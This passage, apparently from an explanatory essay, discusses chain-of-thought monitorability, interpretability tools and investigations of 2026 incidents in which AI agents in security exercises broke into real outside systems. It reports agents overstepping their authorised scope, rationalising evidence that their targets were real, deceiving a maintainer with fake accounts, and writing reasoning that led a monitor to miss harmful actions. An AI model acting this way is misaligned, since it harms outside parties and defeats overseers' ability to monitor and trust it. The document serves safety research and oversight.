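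**Control over the text.** A person who thinks aloud can decide to talk about something else, but would probably find that hard while solving a difficult puzzle. Reasoning models used to have a similar difficulty. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that the models of the time struggled to control their chains of thought, even when told that someone was monitoring them. By September, Astra obeyed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning in 60.9 per cent of chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5.

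In one of these tests, the models had to name an official known by a nickname without reasoning about the question. The two older models discussed the instruction and then wrote down a likely answer anyway. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and dust in the air, then answered correctly, so its text did not show how it found the name. But recalling a name takes little serial reasoning, and OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra can conceal longer reasoning inside unrelated text.

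*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study at OpenAI, found that models that had learned to predict text better could do more without a chain of thought, as could models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over what it wrote. Neither ability is a direct measure of monitorability, but the researchers expect both trends to make more intelligent models harder to monitor.

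Pachocki adds that reasoning is becoming mixed up with messages to people, other AIs and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so they can no longer easily leave the reasoning unsupervised. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. The argument from the transformer's design still holds, but it now covers less of what models do, because they can do more reasoning without writing it down.

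### What the text can tell us about goals

A chain of thought is most useful for finding out what a model is working on now. If an agent writes that it needs a failing test to pass before it can finish, and then edits the code to make it pass, the text and the actions support each other. This is the same kind of evidence as Cathy's remark about returning the boat. Chains of thought are also useful for studying long plans, since an agent that works for hours probably has to write down some of its subgoals.

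The text may also show how the model understands its task. In the maze prompt with the letters K and G swapped, a model that writes "G is only a key here, so I should head for K" has evidently interpreted the instructions as intended. The route it takes is still the better test, because the models Turpin and colleagues studied gave sensible reasons for answers that depended on something else.

Silence is much weaker evidence. Suppose there is an even chance that some hint influenced an answer, and that the model mentions hints it used 25 per cent of the time, like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and never mentions any others. If the chain of thought doesn't mention the hint, the probability that it had an influence is

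(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.43.

Reading the chain of thought has lowered the probability that the model used the hint only from 50 to 43 per cent. If the model reported 90 per cent of the hints it used, a chain of thought that didn't mention the hint would lower the probability to about 9 per cent. Readers need to know how often the model would have mentioned the thing they are worried about before they take its absence as reassuring.

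Standing goals are especially likely to go unmentioned. The maze agent's attraction to useless keys could have affected its choices without involving any step it needed to write out, just as the position of the stockings affected people's choices. The same may be true of a tendency to please the user or to earn a reward. Asking the model afterwards why it chose a route would not solve the problem, because its explanation might be no better than an outsider's guess.

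Written reasoning also describes one situation at a time. Like the two imaginary Sokoban networks, two language models with different goals could write identical reasoning until the situation changed.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on words

Puzzle researchers could check protocols against pauses, like Cathy's, and eye movements. Eye movements could show which part of a problem a person was looking at, including parts they never mentioned.

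Timing is less useful for studying a language model, because an ordinary transformer does about the same amount of computation for every token. Its attention heads are closer to eye movements, since they show which earlier parts of the text the model draws information from. But a model can attend to a word without it affecting the answer, just as people can look at something without using it, so a causal intervention, which the psychologists could not make, is a stronger test.

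Comparing the text with such a test gives four possible results, three of which have appeared in the experiments on people:

| | It affected the behaviour | It didn't affect the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **The person or model reports it** | Cathy's need to return the boat | Maier's twirling weight |
| **The person or model doesn't report it** | The position of the stockings | Nothing to explain |

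A reader can't distinguish the two cases in either row from the text alone, but an intervention could. For the maze agent, researchers could collect moves towards a useless key and sort them by whether the chain of thought mentions the key. They could then weaken the model's representation of the key just before each move. If the model stopped detouring when its chain of thought hadn't mentioned the key, the key had influenced it without being reported. Since single-layer changes never redirected this agent, the test may require changes in several places at once.

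Decoding a model's activations can at least suggest what to investigate. Anthropic turned Claude's activations into sentences to check whether it had recognised that it was being tested. The sentences indicated that it had on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of real conversations. They also indicated this awareness in tests where the model's written reasoning almost never mentioned it. The low rate in real conversations makes it unlikely that the method finds test awareness everywhere. But these results don't show whether recognising a test changed what Claude did.

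Ericsson and Simon's distinction between what people can and can't report may also apply to language models. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the representations a model can put into words form a workspace, an idea they take from theories of the human mind. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this workspace to the thoughts people can describe, control and reason with, unlike the automatic processing that keeps people upright. If the comparison is sound, a model might report an unwritten goal in the workspace if asked, but could only guess at one outside it. By finding out where a goal is, researchers could learn whether better questions might help or whether they have to rely on activations.

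Pachocki hopes to combine the two kinds of evidence by training monitors with direct access to a network's internals. Such monitors would need the same protection from training pressure as the chain of thought. If developers rewarded a model for not triggering an activation monitor, training could favour activations that the monitor misclassifies, just as penalising what a model writes can train it to leave that content out.

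## Explaining what frontier agents did in the 2026 security tests

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to work out what several of its models were trying to do when they broke into real computer systems during security exercises. It had logs of their actions and written reasoning, and could examine their activations. The case is therefore a good test of how far research on planning in puzzles helps explain an agent's behaviour.

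In each exercise, a model had to find a hidden piece of information, called a flag, on a practice network. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and three other models broke into systems unrelated to the exercises.

When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in July, it called them closer to operational failures. It said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation, but its only evidence was what the models had written. In September, it wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

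In the September assessment, Anthropic faults the models for biased reasoning, meaning they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and for recklessness, meaning they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. METR agreed to investigate independently, with access to Anthropic's employees and further transcripts.

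### Five ways to study a belief

Anthropic combined several methods because each has a different weakness:

| Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Read the model's chain of thought | Models leave things out |
| Pause the run and ask the model a question | The wording affects the answer |
| Show one piece of evidence to a fresh copy of the model | The copy hasn't seen the instructions either |
| Edit the transcript and let the model continue from there (resampling) | The model may just continue its earlier misbehaviour |
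| Decode the model's activations | The tools can invent details |

Anthropic says it trusts the first two most because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But both depend on the model reporting its reasons accurately, which the July account took for granted. Resampling doesn't depend on this, since researchers can compare what the model does before and after an edit.

### Evidence that Mythos 5 explained away

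Mythos 5 reached the real internet about 30 actions into a run of nearly 1,900. At one point it wrote that a website's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, it wrote that attacking the real site would not be okay, but that it was fairly confident the site was simulated.

Fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged 79 per cent of the outputs from this run to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly made that judgement about only 1 per cent. It described 72 per cent as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the rest.

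Some of this gap is reasonable, because Mythos 5 had read that it had no internet access and the fresh copies had not. Suppose that this statement made a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and that each realistic output was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. If the outputs were independent, then after n of them

odds in favour of a simulation = 99 / 2ⁿ,

which falls below 1 after seven outputs. Real outputs aren't independent, since one elaborate simulation could produce them all. Still, Mythos 5 saw far more than seven, and it never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

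As the run went on, the model also became less likely to acknowledge, when asked, that its actions might affect real systems. It did so in up to 88 per cent of its answers shortly after committing to its plan, in only about 15 per cent by action 250, and in almost none later. In another comparison, the share of answers acknowledging this rose from 13 to 27 per cent when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. When the model admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent.

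The resampling results are the most informative. Just before the model committed to its plan, the researchers added signs that its surroundings were real. The share of continuations in which the model said they were real, or might be, rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. But it still acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of continuations, as often as without the added signs. If the attack had depended on the model's belief that it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack less likely.

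Mythos 5 held back from carrying out the plan only after an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 per cent of continuations. So the model did respond to whether its target was real, but only when the evidence was unambiguous.

A reminder of which systems were in scope also worked, but its effect faded quickly. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40 per cent of the time when it had taken three turns since. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues mainly because it has already been continuing.

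One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's chain of thought, and about 50 per cent when the researchers removed the chain of thought. The model's written statements about a simulation had led the system to classify its actions as harmless.

### What the activations added

Anthropic's main tool for reading the activations was the natural language autoencoder, or NLA, the method behind the readable sentences about rhymes and test awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Their joint score is

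share explained = 1 − (average squared error / average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

The researchers first train both copies on summaries of the text the model was reading, which typically gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They then reward the first copy for writing descriptions that help the second, and the score rises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score doesn't require the descriptions to be true. For example, given a text about a historical dynasty, an NLA may name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears at several neighbouring tokens.

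Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a causal test of one NLA description. They took the description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations at the line break of the carrot couplet and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, so the model used at least some of the information in the description.

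The evidence from the Mythos 5 run is weaker. In 234 actions, the model's reasoning referred to a simulation. In 44 of these (19 per cent), the NLA indicated that the surroundings were real, although the nearby text expressed no doubt that they were simulated. In one case, the model wrote about a simulated payment page and the NLA described a real one. The NLA's description might reflect an unspoken doubt, or it might only reflect what the page looked like. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know how often an NLA describes a convincing fake page as real.

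A second tool measured how closely activations resembled those that usually precede words such as "perhaps". The resemblance appeared at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in a matched set. Anthropic considers both results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model's statements didn't reflect its internal state. The experiments on this run changed the transcript, not the activations, so they don't show that a hidden doubt influenced the model's actions.

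### Giving up and asking permission

The second model, an unreleased research model, lost its target when the practice machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It used roughly 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that this network was a complete replica. It then attacked strangers' systems until it recognised a real company's name and stopped.

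This looks like a model that cares about real victims, but stopping may have been luck. When the researchers reran that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If it had the same independent chance in every later stretch of ten actions, then over n stretches

chance of stopping = 1 − 0.945ⁿ,

or about 68 per cent over 200 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated instead, a model that didn't stop at first might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

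The model gave up much more readily when it had permission. When the researchers added an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 involved in the fourth incident had tried to quit on its own, but the command failed because of another configuration error. It tried seven more times during the run. Some of what looks like determined pursuit of the flag therefore came from having no way to stop.

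NLA descriptions also hinted at rationalization in the research model. In 210 answers, the model said that it wouldn't attack a real target but carried on with the task, and in 10 of these the descriptions consistently suggested that it was making excuses. Anthropic found no such signal in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. However, only 15 of the model's other answers to this question ended without the model continuing. If the comparison used only those 15, there would be about a 48 per cent chance of finding no signal in them, even if the true rate were the same in both groups.

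Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission, because the company shared a name with the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise. Resampling separated the two beliefs:

| Evidence added to the transcript | Continuations in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was several years old | 67% |
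| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23%, almost all only reading |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Opus 4.7's behavior changed greatly with evidence about permission but hardly at all with more evidence that the company was real. This supports the claim that it was pursuing the flag within what it took to be the rules. It was still reckless, because it almost never checked what the rules were. When the researchers asked who had authorized it to enter a real company's system, it always conceded that nobody had.

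### A replica is also a simulation

A handful of runs can't show how common such behaviour is, so Anthropic built simulated exercises in which the only way to succeed was to go out of bounds. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system, in 82 per cent of runs. The rate was much lower for its successors, at 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. But it was lower still for two older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, at 21 and 22 per cent, so the results are stronger evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually bad than that models steadily improved.

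Anthropic warns against relying on the exact rates. An automated auditor ran the exercises and tried to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often similar conditions occur in ordinary use. The newer models took severely harmful actions only after writing that they were in a simulation, which was true in these exercises.

This is the same problem as with the two imaginary Sokoban networks. One model might harm only targets that it has good reason to think are simulated, while another might call any target simulated whenever that lets it continue. The two can behave identically in a replica. They would behave differently on the real internet, where no one can safely run the test, or in a replica too convincing for the first model to recognize as one.

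Mythos 5 had also gone beyond the intended scope in tests by the UK's AISI, which had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

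Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, describe AISI's own experiments in simulated versions of the test. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it targeted were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models. They recommend treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says it knows it is in one.

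XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Recognising a test could raise or lower the rate of harmful behaviour, since a model might behave well to pass or take harmful actions because nobody is really at risk.

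### Looking for counterparts in the puzzles

The path-extending mechanism from Sokoban explains little of this. Premise 1 largely holds for the Sokoban network, but researchers have no comparable account of Mythos 5. Anthropic's experiments identified changes to a transcript that alter the model's behaviour, but not the parts of the network that produce that behaviour.

For premise 2, research on goal misgeneralization is more relevant than research on planning. Many of Anthropic's training tasks use mock websites and applications. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. The surroundings in those episodes were in fact simulated, just as the coin in CoinRun's training levels was always at the right-hand end. Anthropic suggests that training on mock websites and applications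 may bias models towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. The behaviour became less common as Mythos 5's training went on, which counts against the idea that training was steadily rewarding it, and Anthropic found no definite root cause. But Anthropic has evidence that different training helps. It trained one version of the model on more tasks designed to teach limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. This version averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale for the severity of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Varying the coin's position helped the CoinRun agent in much the same way.

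Premise 3 is poorly supported. Mythos 5 interpreted the same output differently in and out of context, and an instruction had much less effect within three turns. The Sokoban network, by contrast, receives the whole board again at every step, so a record of its own moves never builds up and obscures its information about the walls.

Premise 4 requires Mythos 5 to contain the Sokoban mechanism, but nobody has shown that it does. During the long Mythos 5 run, the system twice condensed the transcript to save space. After the second time, the share of answers that acknowledged possible real-world harm rose from almost zero to about 40 per cent. This suggests that the accumulated text helped sustain the model's story and keep the model on course, whereas the Sokoban network carries its plan in its internal state.

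Premise 5 also fails in an important way, because Sokoban levels have solutions, but two of the exercises had become impossible when the target was gone. The closest match among the puzzles is the set of river crossings in *The Illusion of Thinking* that were accidentally unsolvable.

The three main facts about the incidents compare with the toy planning studies as follows:

| Fact to explain | Nearest counterpart | What the puzzle lacks |
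|---|---|---|
| Persistence | A Sokoban route that gets ahead suppresses its rivals | A way to give up, or harm from continuing |
| Biased reading of evidence | None | A test of whether a plan changes what the network detects |
| Response to authorization | None | A rule that the player is able to break |

The second row shows the most interesting gap. In Sokoban, information about a wall travels back along a planned route and weakens it. In the Mythos 5 run, the plan seems instead to have influenced how the model read the evidence.

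The logic of the small experiments did carry over. Adding a notice about permission to Opus 4.7's transcript is like repainting a target in Sokoban. In both cases, researchers change one feature that two explanations treat differently, then check which explanation predicted the result. They can do this without assuming that the two systems share any mechanism.

### Laboratories change direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already moved away from the kind of research that produced the Sokoban findings. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It would work directly on safety problems and measure progress with proxy tasks, objective tests that stand in for the real aim. Neel Nanda had earlier led the research that found the Clock method in a small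 network.

Their main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero in Anthropic's usual alignment tests. Researchers then subtracted a direction associated with recognising an evaluation from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They didn't need a full account of the model to do this. A similar experiment on the simulated security exercises might help settle the disagreement over why the newer models behaved better.

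The team's experience with sparse autoencoders also influenced the change. Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on these tools and improved how accurately the tools reproduced activations, but they couldn't tell how useful a smaller error was. They learned more from practical tests. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on the tools' features to work better on unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly didn't. They still don't rule out complete reverse-engineering or say that others should stop attempting it.

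In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda adds that today's models are good enough to provide evidence about questions that researchers once had to approach blindly. This weakens one traditional reason for studying toy systems, because if a frontier model already shows a worrying behaviour, researchers can study it in that model.

Anthropic announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into components. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning. Another is the demand for investigations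 like those into the security incidents, which often depend on what a model was "thinking". The team still plans to do basic research, but now on how models think and generalize.

### The case for continuing with small systems

Some researchers think the pragmatic approach gives up too much. One commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that nobody can predict the uses of the most important discoveries, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to justify their work by its likely effects within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from modest, incremental work. The comparison with Newton has a selection problem, because people remember the curiosity-driven projects that succeeded.

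*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that if researchers judge every method by whether it beats simpler ones that don't look inside the model, they will keep the methods that score well, whether or not those methods produce understanding. The essay's example is the NLA, which can't show which part of an activation led to a description and may invent the thoughts that a monitor is looking for. The Mythos 5 investigators had this problem when they couldn't tell whether the descriptions revealed a doubt.

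Researchers could make such tools more reliable by testing them on small systems with known contents. The Sokoban network wouldn't work for testing an NLA, because an NLA starts from a copy of the network under study, and that copy has to be able to write. But researchers could give a small language model a known goal and check how often the NLA's descriptions were right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar with a larger model that its developers had deliberately made misaligned. AI agents that investigated the model with NLAs found the cause of the misalignment more often than agents without them.

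Large models allow controlled experiments on training too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 environments that could be beaten by cheating. In a simulated exercise modelled on another company's security incident, this version attacked an outside system in 38 per cent of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. This experiment is much closer to the incidents than Sokoban is. It links this kind of training to such attacks, but doesn't show how the training leads to them.

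Researchers could look for that mechanism by adding the missing facts to a puzzle. To study persistence, they could include unsolvable levels in a network's training, add a move that ends the level, and vary the penalty for using it. To study authorization, they could add squares that the player can enter even when a signal at the start of the level forbids it. By varying the number of moves between the signal and the choice, they could test whether the prohibition weakens, as Mythos 5's scope reminder did, and where in the network this happens.

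Biased reading of evidence would need boards with some blurred squares that could be either wall or floor. Researchers would insert a plan into the path channels, sometimes through a blurred square and sometimes around it, then use a probe to read what the network takes the square to be:

bias = share read as floor when the plan crosses it − share read as floor when the plan avoids it.

If the probe read "floor" 70 per cent of the time in the first case and 50 per cent in the second, the bias would be 20 percentage points. Because the researchers chose the plan themselves, the difference couldn't arise from the network planning only through squares it had already classified as floor. They could then trace the weights through which the plan influences perception, and use the result to decide where to intervene in a language model replaying the Mythos 5 transcript that Anthropic has published.
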